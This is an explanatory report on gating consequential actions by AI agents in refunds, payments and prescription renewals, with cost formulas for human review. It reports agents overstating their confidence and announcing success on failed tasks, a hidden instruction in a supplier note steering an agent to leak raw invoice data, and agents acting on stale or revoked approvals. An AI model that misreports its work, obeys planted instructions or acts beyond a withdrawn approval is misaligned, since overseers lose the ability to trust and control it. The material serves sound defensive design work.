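# AI agents in customer service, finance and medicine: which actions need a human check, and who is accountable

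## What these agents do and what it means to gate an action

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out. Where a chatbot would tell a customer how refunds work, an agent can open the order, check the delivery date and send the money back. Shops, banks and clinics have begun to give agents such work, sometimes for hours or weeks with nobody watching each step. Many of the steps are harmless, but some change a person's money, health, rights or access and are hard or impossible to undo. These are consequential actions, and anyone who runs an agent has to decide which of them should wait for permission.

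A gate is a point at which an action cannot proceed until a person or a fixed rule allows it. Gates exist because agents make two kinds of error. A wrong action is one that the agent carries out but should not have, such as refunding a fraudster or sending a payment twice. A wrong hold is a refusal, delay or escalation (handing the case to a person to decide) of something that should have gone ahead. A frozen account can keep a tenant from paying the rent, and a prescription renewal that waits four days for a signature can leave a patient without medicine. Most gates reduce wrong actions but increase wrong holds, so their value depends on how much staff time and waiting the check adds.

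Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature and differing definitions among AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a survey of the financial sector for the nonprofit FinRegLab, noted that some firms also use the word for copilots and advice chatbots that cannot act on anyone's behalf. A product's label is therefore poor evidence of whether it can take actions such as moving money.

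### The loop and its parts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses an expense claim to illustrate how an agent works. A user gives Claude, the company's model, photographs of receipts from a business trip. Claude reads the amount and vendor from each one and submits the expense through the employer's system, which flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it pauses to ask the user whether it may fetch the expense policy. Once the user agrees, it reads the policy and continues. At each step, Claude plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. It works out the sequence as it goes, whereas in ordinary automation a programmer fixes each branch in advance.

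In an agent, the model produces the next step. Tools are the functions it can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Permissions determine which tools it may use and on which records. The harness is the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and contains the operator's instructions. Memory is mostly the running text of the task, which the harness feeds back to the model at each step, plus any files the agent has saved.

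What an agent can do and how freely it does it are separate matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" to mean an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can contact. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without human intervention. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that this depends on how someone has configured the system rather than on the tools it has. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all night unsupervised is more autonomous, and much less dangerous, than one that has access to a bank's whole payment system but must ask before every transfer.

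A rule for an agent can be written in its instructions or enforced by the harness. An instruction such as "ask before refunding more than $100" works as long as the model still has it in context and follows it. A limit in the harness makes the refund tool fail above $100 whatever the model produces. The two may have the same effect in a five-minute conversation, but their effects differ over a week.

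### What changes when an agent runs for days

A long-running agent works for hours, days or longer and takes many actions between contacts with a person. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes one that keeps working toward a single goal across many sessions, leaving its workspace orderly enough for the next session to continue. Such runs are becoming more common, at least in programming, where Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working on its own for longer.

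Memory is the first problem with long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task exceeds it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects rules. On one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three prohibitions. They could not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap or derive from the original. On average, the first summary lost about one of the three prohibitions, and by the tenth about two were gone. The goal and the work in progress survived because the agent could reread its own files, whereas the prohibitions had existed only in the discarded text.

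The problem was hard to detect from task scores, which hardly changed for the two models with the largest context windows when the researchers forced compaction earlier and more often. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which user constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17% of the time, though that test used mostly smaller open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting the history short.

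All of this evidence comes from coding and simulated tasks, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a refund desk. The mechanism, however, isn't specific to code. "Check with me before cancelling anything" is the kind of instruction that a summary drops, and a customer who gave it on Monday can't tell on Thursday that it is gone. A gate meant to last for days belongs in the harness or in the payment system behind it.

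Over a long run, an agent can repeat a $40 mistake a thousand times before anyone looks. The harness can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that harnesses encode assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can stop being true as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. A deployer that swaps in a new model should therefore test its gates again.

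### Which actions are at stake

Refunds are the clearest case of an action that agents now take. In December, Amazon's cloud business added refund processing to the agents it sells to customer service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes a system in which a person still makes the decision. Once an adviser at the cosmetics company has decided to give a customer a discount code, the adviser types a prompt and the software clicks through the screens. Doing this by hand used to take the adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens.

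Customers use agents too. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes one that phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers. People can also let agents buy things for them, although Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protection murky when something goes wrong.

For the securities industry there is a first inventory from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, drew on staff conversations with member firms to list six types of agent that the industry is beginning to explore:

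- Conversational agents interpret requests in speech or text, then answer or execute tasks across several systems.
- Software development agents write, test and debug code and manage infrastructure.
- Fraud detection and prevention agents run routine fraud checks and escalate faster.
- Trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents monitor alerts and trading for manipulation, insider dealing and other prohibited practices.
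- Process automation and optimization agents run and adapt business workflows within defined parameters.
- Trade execution agents analyse markets, generate strategies and place the trades.

The list shows interest in agents well beyond chat. The last type on it acts directly on client money, and a fraud agent may do so by stopping a payment. The list doesn't give the number of firms or specify how much supervision each type gets. It describes trade execution only as having "varying levels of human oversight".

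*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes fraud agents that decline or hold live transactions with no person involved at that moment. It also lists refunds, service credits, credit limits, disputes and account changes as work for customer-facing agents, with the firm choosing whether the agent executes the action or drafts it for an employee. The table marks such cases "firm's choice". Its medical entries show the usual arrangement, in which a clinician signs. The exception is prescription renewal, which an agent carries out in Utah's pilots.

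| Sector | Action | Can anyone undo it? | When an error shows | Harmed by a wrong action | Harmed by a wrong hold | Agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Refund | Partly; recovering money is slow | Overpayment at audit, refusal at once | Business | Customer | Take it |
| Service | Credit or discount | Yes, until the customer spends it | Days to weeks | Business | Customer | Carry it out at an adviser's prompt; otherwise firm's choice |
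| Service | Cancellation | Often, unless the old price or booking has gone | When service stops or the next bill arrives | Customer who loses service | Customer who keeps paying | Firm's choice |
| Service | Account change | The setting, yes; a thief's use of it, no | Hours to weeks | Account owner | Owner locked out | Firm's choice |
| Service | Promise about policy | At a cost to trust, and perhaps in law | When the customer relies on it | Customer, then business | Customer left without an answer | Take it whenever they answer |
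| Finance | Payment | Seldom after settlement; card disputes help | At the next statement | Payer | Payer facing late fees, and payee | Take purchases, often after the user approves |
| Finance | Trade | Only by a reverse trade at the new price | Seconds to days | Investor | Investor who misses the price | Firms are exploring it |
| Finance | Credit limit | The limit, yes; debt already drawn, no | Months | Borrower and lender | Borrower | Firm's choice |
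| Finance | Account freeze or declined payment | The freeze, yes; the missed rent, no | At once to the customer, late to the bank | Fraud victim and bank, if fraud goes through | Legitimate customer | Take declines and holds |
| Finance | Dispute decision | On appeal | Days to weeks | Merchant or bank | Customer | Firm's choice |
| Medicine | Prescription renewal | Not after the patient takes the drug | Hours to months | Patient | Patient who runs out | Take it, in Utah's pilots |
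| Medicine | Test order | Until the test happens | When results or bills arrive | Patient and payer | Patient with a late diagnosis | Recommend |
| Medicine | Triage | Only if someone reassesses in time | Minutes to days | Patient sent home too soon | Patient kept waiting | Recommend |
| Medicine | Record entry | Yes, but copies spread | At the next visit, or years later | Patient | Patient whose allergy goes unrecorded | Draft |
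| Medicine | Coverage denial | On appeal; lost time, no | At once to the patient, late to the insurer | Insurer, if it pays in error | Patient | Recommend |

When an agent freezes an account or denies coverage, its act is itself a refusal. Freezing a legitimate account or denying a valid claim therefore counts as a wrong hold, and letting fraud or an invalid claim through counts as a wrong action.

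The two columns on harm show that in customer service and finance, the business, bank or insurer bears much of the loss from wrong actions, while the customer or patient bears almost all the loss from wrong holds. An organisation that sets its gates by its own losses will therefore gate too much. In medicine, the patient bears the harm from both kinds of error, which makes caution harder to define. Delaying a renewal may look safe and still put the patient in hospital.

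Wrong holds are also harder to see than missed fraud. Aldridge and Krawciw observe that fraud losses appear as a figure on a statement, while the cost of turning away an honest customer is diffuse and delayed. In their simulation, a retrained fraud model began to rely on a trait that was unrelated to fraud but stood in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. The share of honest customers it wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% among those with the trait and fell to 5% among the rest. The overall decline rate stayed at about 12.5%, fraud losses hardly moved, and neither measure set off an alarm in the next 200 batches of transactions. The simulation shows that a bank watching only its totals could miss such a change, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens, because the data are synthetic and Aldridge and Krawciw designed the example.

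The same paper proposes ranking agents by risk, with scores from 1 to 3 for autonomy, reversibility, the reach of a failure and how quickly the agent's behaviour changes. These dimensions are sensible, but the formula counts reversibility backwards. The fraud agent gets a 1 on reversibility because the harm of a wrongful decline can't be undone, and that low score reduces its total risk. With equal weights, the agent scores between 2.0 and 2.5, mostly below the paper's threshold of 2.5 for mandatory controls. Reversing the reversibility scale, which should be done before anyone adopts the score, raises the range to between 2.5 and 3.0.

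### The kinds of gate

The most familiar gate is approval before the agent acts. The agent prepares the refund or the renewal, and an approver, the person whose consent the gate requires, says yes or no. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. On tasks with dozens of actions, people start to ignore the prompts, so Anthropic's coding product has the user approve a whole plan at the start. This requires less attention, but the approver consents only to what is in the plan, which did not include the hotel charge above the nightly cap.

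A weaker version lets an action go ahead after a set interval unless somebody intervenes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) lists this as the second of five degrees of oversight. The idea is older than language models; VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* cites an earlier scale of automation on which level six gives the human "a restricted time to veto". Because silence counts as consent, this may be tolerable for a scheduled payment that is still a day away, but it is a poor idea for actions due in the middle of the night, when nobody may be available to intervene.

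An action ceiling needs no one's attention until the agent reaches it. It is a fixed limit on what the agent may do without approval, whatever its confidence. Aldridge and Krawciw give it a simple form. Let v be the size of an action, say the dollars in a refund, and κ the ceiling for that agent. The agent may act alone only if

v ≤ κ

and anything larger goes to a person rather than to automatic refusal. Actions without a price, such as suspending an account, get a score on a severity scale that the institution sets. Confidence plays no part because an agent can misread an ambiguous request and be quite sure of itself.

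One limit per action is not enough. With κ at $100, an agent that issues a thousand mistaken refunds of $90 breaks no rule and loses $90,000. So there is a second ceiling, K, on the total over a period:

sum of v over the period ≤ K

With K set at $5,000 a day, the same agent stops after 55 refunds and a loss of $4,950. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that the limits be set by people outside the team responsible for the agent's performance figures. They also recommend monitoring the total across all agents built on the same model, since one update from the supplier could cause the same error in all of them at once.

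Sometimes the customer is the right person to approve an action. Quick and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval before consequential steps such as a purchase. The customer knows best whether the agent has picked the right shoes, for example. But this works only when the customer would bear the consequences of a mistake, since most people will approve a refund to themselves. A patient's consent to a prescription renewal also doesn't establish that the dose is still safe.

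Developers can also prohibit an action outright. The same ChatGPT Agent refused all bank transfers because OpenAI had trained it to. A trained refusal can fail if someone words a request the right way. Withholding the transfer tool is more reliable, because no prompt can make the agent use a function it doesn't have.

Organisations sometimes review a sample of completed actions in place of a gate, though this is not strictly a gate because the actions have already gone through. A supervisor might check a few dozen of yesterday's refunds, and *Recursive Governance* puts a daily review of the logs at its third degree. Such review costs little and is reasonable for credits and discounts that the business can reverse or afford to lose, but it can only prevent the next error when a patient has already swallowed the drug.

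Ceilings and approvals apply only to actions the agent tries to take, so they don't catch an agent that wrongly refuses a $20 refund. Catching wrongful refusals and delays requires reviewing a sample of cases that includes refusals, setting a deadline for pending approvals, and giving customers a way to reach a person. California has legislated for the last of these. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

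### Five roles for the human

A gate applies at one moment in a job, so describing the person's part in the whole job takes a different vocabulary. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), researchers at the University of Washington, provide one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, and they treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is.

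At the first level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. L'Oréal's adviser with the discount code fits this level. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. At the third, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and executes, stopping to ask for preferences or expertise, and the user can redirect it with comments but may have no way to take over the work directly. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

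The difference between a consultant and an approver is larger than it may seem. In the essay's running example, an agent is writing a research report. It asks a consultant an open question about what the report should look like, but it shows an approver a format it has already chosen, to confirm or reject. The same difference applies when an agent handles a disputed card charge. A consultant asked "what do you make of this merchant's evidence?" has to read the evidence to answer, while an approver shown "deny claim: confirm?" can answer without reading it.

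The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves two problems open at the approver level. Bored approvers may approve requests without checking them properly, and an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may find it hard to recognise them reliably. Fixed ceilings and withheld tools avoid the second problem by taking that judgment away from the agent, but they don't address the first.

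The scale is also difficult to apply to businesses because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In customer service, that is the customer who wants a refund, while the approver is an employee the customer never meets. A single agent can therefore have an operator at one end and an observer at the other, and "the human in the loop" could mean either. Others have nonetheless used the scale. Berchem, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, traces the spectrum in the UK's Mills Review of AI in retail finance to the essay. The review also uses the phrase "AI as Approver", which applies the label to the machine instead of the person, so readers need to check whose role a document is describing.

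### Who answers for the result

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face its consequences, whether or not money is owed. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. One often occurs without the other. A pharmacist may have to justify a prescription renewal to a licensing board even though the patient was not harmed, and a company may compensate a customer without anyone there being able to explain why the agent acted as it did, which leaves the fault uncorrected.

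Five parties may be accountable for an agent's actions. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer uses it with its own customers, accounts or patients. When a shop buys Amazon's refund agent, Amazon is the developer and the shop is the deployer. The approver consents to particular actions, and is usually an employee with a queue of them to review. A licensed professional, such as a physician or a broker, may also be the approver, but answers to a regulator or licensing board as well as to an employer. The customer or patient is the most likely to be harmed, and sometimes gave the instruction. For example, subscribers to the telephone agent that PYMNTS describes are legally responsible for its calls.

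Explaining a decision requires a record of it. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a banking conference panel that discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The bank then cannot tell whether the agent overspent or the customer regrets a purchase they authorised. Even when the record is complete, it can be unclear who owns a decision that relies on several suppliers' components. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want one named owner for the combined system, in addition to those who manage each supplier.

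*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 paper on liability for AI agents, and the think tank interface both draw a parallel with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. They argue that responsibility for agents should likewise move to developers as the user's control shrinks. This seems right for a consumer whose agent allows no intervention, but it fits a business less well. Unlike a car's occupant, who does not choose how the car drives itself, a deployer often chooses its agent's permissions, its limits and whether anyone approves its actions. If liability passed to the developer whenever human control was reduced, a deployer could escape liability by removing its own gates.

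## Theory: when a human check is worth its cost

A human check adds work and delay to every action it covers but helps only with the few that are wrong. It is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the added work and delay. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cites early "mixed-initiative" interfaces, which made a similar comparison before language models existed. Their designers compared the expected value of acting, asking the user and doing nothing, and counted interrupting the user as a drawback.

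### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the unrecoverable loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let d be the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and c the cost of one review, which is mostly staff time. Let H be the average cost per correct action of delays and mistaken refusals.

Without a gate, the expected loss on an action is p·L. With a gate, someone pays c every time. The approver misses a share 1−d of the wrong actions, which still cost p·(1−d)·L, and the correct ones now cost (1−p)·H in delays and mistaken refusals. The gate is worth having if

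c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·H < p·L

which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·H

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a $40 refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, a review costs $3, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds. The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $40 = $0.64, so it isn't worth its cost, even without counting the customer's wait. A $50,000 transfer is wrong much less often, say 0.2% of the time, but review by the same person prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $80. If the review itself costs $15 (c) and the delay costs $5 (H), the total cost is about $20, well below the loss prevented.

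Prescription renewals are a closer call. Suppose a wrong renewal costs $2,000, a review costs $8 and catches 80% of wrong renewals, and delay and mistaken refusal cost an average of $10 per correct renewal. If 1% of renewals are wrong, review prevents an average of $16 of loss per renewal and costs $17.90. If 2% are wrong, it prevents $32 and costs $17.80. Review is therefore worth its cost at a 2% error rate but not at 1%.

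| Case (illustrative) | Loss prevented | Cost of the gate | Worth gating? | Lowest d that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, p = 2% | $0.64 | $3.00, plus any delay | No | None |
| $50,000 transfer, p = 0.2% | $80.00 | $19.99 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Renewal, p = 1% | $16.00 | $17.90 | No | 0.90 |
| Renewal, p = 2% | $32.00 | $17.80 | Yes | 0.45 |

Even a perfect approver would save only 80 cents per refund, so better staff would not make that check worth its cost. For the transfer, the check would be worth its cost even if the approver missed three out of four wrong payments.

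*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads bank statements and invoices. A person should check a field only if the cost of review, plus the loss from errors that survive it, is lower than the expected loss from accepting the field unchecked. The formula has no term for H, although the paper mentions queueing delay as something a fuller model may need. Leaving H out, as a clinic would if it counted only its own costs, can reverse the answer. For the renewal at 1%, the benefit is then $16 and the cost $8, so the check wrongly appears worthwhile.

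The cost assigned to a wrong hold matters just as much when software decides alone. In the fraud simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw, declining an honest payment costs a tenth as much as missing a fraud, so the cheapest policy is to decline every payment with a fraud probability above about 9%. Ten out of eleven payments right at that threshold are honest. Doubling the cost of a wrong decline would raise the threshold to about 17%.

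### Four triggers compared

Deployers can't work out all five quantities for every action, so they rely on triggers, which are conditions simple enough for software to check. Roitman (2026) combines three triggers in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The agent escalates if its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Aldridge and Krawciw's fixed ceiling resembles the spending limit but also covers actions without a price.

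| Trigger | Part of the rule it stands for | Wrong actions it lets through | Wrong holds it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | p, as the agent estimates it | Those the agent is sure about | Correct actions in unfamiliar cases |
| Irreversibility | Whether L is recoverable | Reversible mistakes, however many | Routine actions that nobody can undo |
| Spending limit | L, in money | Cheap actions with costly effects, such as a record entry | Correct payments above the limit |
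| Fixed ceiling | L, in money or severity | Mistakes below the ceiling | Correct actions above the ceiling |

None of the four contains H. A deployer can add it only by choosing where to set them.

If an agent's confidence were accurate, it would be the best of these triggers, because it would stop only the doubtful cases. Even then, the threshold would have to vary with the stakes. Solving the cost rule for p gives the error rate at which a gate breaks even:

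p = (c + H) / (d·L + H)

This is about 0.05% for the transfer and 1.1% for the renewal. For the refund it is 9.4%, leaving out the customer's wait. An agent would need to be 99.95% sure of the transfer to skip review, but only 91% sure of the refund. A single threshold of 95% would send some refunds to review unnecessarily and let through transfers that someone should have checked. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* likewise concludes that one threshold can't suit fields whose errors have different consequences.

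Agents' estimates of their own success are not nearly accurate enough to decide which work can skip a human check. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 hard programming tasks and then asked the same models how likely the work was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so a rule that skipped human review at 0.7 would have let those failures through. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the problem, but 45% of estimates on failed tasks still reached 0.7.

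A deployer can easily correct for a steady overestimate by learning that "90%" means 40%, but this doesn't help if a model can't tell good work from bad. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, a finished success got a higher rating than a finished failure only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The tests used coding tasks and models from early 2026, and a refund may be easier to judge than a software patch. Overconfidence has persisted in newer models, at least in technical work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and every model overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

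Confidence can still be a useful trigger for human review of some agents. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the least confident answers went to human review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Because accuracy scores alone don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a deployer that wants to use confidence as a trigger should test this on its own cases.

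Using another model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announce when they have finished tasks in everyday apps, and they had announced success in 75.8% of their failures. Models checking the logs tended to accept the confident closing message as evidence. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer a signal taken from inside the model before it produces an answer, partly because fraudsters can probe a score that the system reveals. When the signal is weak, they send the payment to a person instead of declining it automatically. That protects honest customers from one kind of wrong hold, but a wrong answer still gets through when both the internal signal and the agent's stated confidence are high.

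A ceiling catches such errors because it applies regardless of the agent's confidence. For example, a customer might write "send the rest to my landlord", meaning the rest of this month's rent, and the agent might take it to mean the rest of the balance. If the agent is 98% sure of its reading, the payment passes a 95% confidence threshold, but a ceiling below the amount still stops it.

The check also delays every correct payment above the ceiling. Of 1,000 transfers of $50,000 with p at 0.2%, an average of two are wrong and the approver catches 1.6. The other 998 customers wait, more than 600 for each wrong transfer caught. If each wait costs $5, the total is about $5,000, far less than the $80,000 of losses that review prevents. If each wait costs $100, which is possible if a late payment loses someone a house purchase, the total is $99,800 and review does more harm than good.

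The cost rule also shows where to put the ceiling. Solving it for L gives

κ = (c + (1−p)·H) / (p·d)

With the numbers above, κ is about $12,500 for transfers and $190 for refunds. The refund figure is higher if we count the customer's wait. Both figures assume that large actions are no more likely to be wrong than small ones. Where fraudsters aim for large sums, the ceiling should be lower.

A trigger based only on irreversibility ignores the size of the loss and the chance of error. Under Roitman's rule, every prescription renewal waits for review, even when review costs more than it saves. The rule holds any action that meets one of its three conditions, and the other two cannot release it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility, and sends a person only those that no fixed rule already forbids or allows. It warns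 that broad categories block safe actions, while narrow ones are a burden to maintain. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, which sorting actions does not address, so a trigger for medical actions should account for the harm of delaying an action as well as the harm of taking it.

Ceilings on payments have a different weakness. They won't stop an agent from making a wrong promise about a refund policy, because no money moves when the agent makes it. Aldridge and Krawciw would count what a customer might foreseeably spend in reliance on the promise. That is sensible in principle, but an agent answering a general question often can't determine the amount.

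### One mistake repeated, and harmless steps that add up

The cost rule applies to one action at a time, so it works badly when mistakes share a cause. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds of $40 with p at 2% and the errors are independent, about 200 refunds are wrong and the loss is about $8,000, while reviewing every refund would cost $30,000. If the 2% is instead the chance that the agent has misread the returns policy and will get every refund wrong, the expected loss is still $8,000, but the actual loss is either nothing or $400,000. A $100 ceiling on each refund would not prevent the larger loss, because each refund is only $40.

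The remedy is to apply the rule to the agent's reading of the policy. A $3 human check of one early refund, with the same 80% chance of catching the error, prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $400,000 = $6,400. So it is well worth looking for the error once, near the start, even though it isn't worth looking for in every refund. But the refund checked has to be one that the misread rule covers. If the agent has misread only the rule for returns after 30 days, checking returns made within 30 days won't reveal the error.

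If nobody checks the agent's actions, a cumulative ceiling limits the damage only as long as the agent stays stopped after reaching it. If a limit of $5,000 a day resets each morning, the agent will finish all 10,000 refunds in 80 days. Aldridge and Krawciw instead have the agent stop acting alone until someone has reviewed the breach.

This ceiling also holds valid refunds, for instance when a faulty kettle leads hundreds of honest customers to ask for their money back on the same day. If the agent instead misreads the policy and refuses 10,000 valid refunds, customers lose the same $400,000 without the agent approaching the limit, so deployers need a second alarm for an unusual number of refusals.

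Errors can also feed later errors, as when an agent enters a wrong address on Monday and ships to it all week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a share a of actions that go ahead unreviewed, an expected harm h from each, and a factor β for how strongly errors spread. If h is less than the cost of review c, the best share is

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5 and h at roughly a third of c, the paper puts a at 0.78, so a person reviews about a fifth of the actions. If errors didn't spread, the best choice would be to review none. The parameters are invented, and the model treats all actions as alike, so it gives an amount of review without indicating which actions to choose.

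Some violations consist entirely of permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. The researchers built a monitor that records which data each file came from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of violations that one test agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

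*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that some rules concern the relation between separate runs of an agent, so a monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect a breach without also flagging runs that comply. A bank's duty to treat similar claims alike is one such rule. Refusing one customer's claim may look reasonable until someone compares it with a similar claim that the bank paid. In the paper's tests, nine language models approved nearly every step of a constructed violation, but flagged it when they saw both runs together. A deployer with such duties has to compare cases afterwards, no matter how many approvals it requires beforehand.

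### Stale approvals, silence and frozen evidence

An agent that works for days may get approval on Monday and act on Thursday. By then the invoice may have changed, or the approver may have withdrawn consent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws that developers had since fixed in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts had changed, for example after a script had been rewritten.

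Agents don't reliably check for such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models the rule about authorisation and then changed the facts behind the approval during the task. Without a notice of the change, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown it. A timely notice stopped nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by the other two.

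Under the proposed remedy, the system that carries out the action checks right before acting that the approval is still valid, that it names this exact action and that the facts behind it haven't changed. In coding tests with three of the models, a check on the code version alone let through all 12 releases for which the researcher had revoked approval. The full check blocked all 12, and in 11 of those cases the agent then published to a test site it had permission to use. The full check typically took less than a millisecond, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

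All these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves payment of an invoice, the supplier revises it, and the manager approves the revised version but then withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for one matching the current invoice will find both, although the live approval covers only the original invoice. An agent may also reuse an approval by resending a refund request that timed out. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) ties each approval to one exact action and a stored count of how many times it may run, which retries and helper agents can't reset.

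*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a frozen record, stored before any irreversible action, of the evidence the approver saw, the decision, the policy version in force and a digital fingerprint of the exact item approved. A separate component, which alone holds the password or key needed to act, compares the pending action with that record and blocks the action if they differ. For a disputed card charge, the record would show whether the merchant's evidence was on the approver's screen, which also helps if someone has to explain the decision later.

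Strict matching causes unnecessary holds. If any change to a patient's record cancels an approval, a corrected phone number sends the renewal back to the queue. The deployer has to decide in advance which facts matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an earlier decision to apply to a new case only if the policy is the same, the relevant evidence matches exactly and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient.

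They replayed 271,035 past decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions to see how much work this would save. Exact matching would have avoided 0.9% of reviews for code, 16.8% for translations and 72% for writing suggestions, but about 38% of the reused decisions in the writing data differed from what the person had actually decided. A further rule waived review for supposedly low-risk translations. About 63% of the extra reviews it skipped had ended differently, usually because a person had edited the text. A difference isn't necessarily an error, and none of the data comes from finance or medicine, but the results are a good reason to test any rule that exempts "routine" cases before relying on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that a complete record doesn't mean the approver was right.

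An approver's failure to respond is harder to record, because there is no decision to store. If an action goes ahead when a timer runs out, each unopened request lowers the gate's catch rate. Suppose the approver opens one request in four in the renewal example at 2%. The effective d drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and review prevents $8 of loss instead of $32. Patients still wait for the timer, so the gate costs about $11.80 and is no longer worth having.

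*Proactive Service Agents* rules out acting while authorisation is unknown, although the agent may ask for it. This rule is clearly right for a large transfer, but less clearly right for a prescription renewal. Renewing without an answer has an expected cost of 0.02 × $2,000 = $40. If going without the medicine would cost the patient $500 on average, treating silence as refusal has an expected cost of 0.98 × $500 = $490. Where the law requires a clinician's consent, the agent can't proceed without it, so the sensible response to silence is to pass the request to a second clinician before the patient's supply runs out.

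### The numbers the theory needs

The cost rule is only as good as the values put into it, and each of them is difficult to obtain. To estimate p, someone has to check a sample of actions thoroughly, and rare errors require large samples. If n independent cases contain no errors, a deployer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below η only when

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − η)

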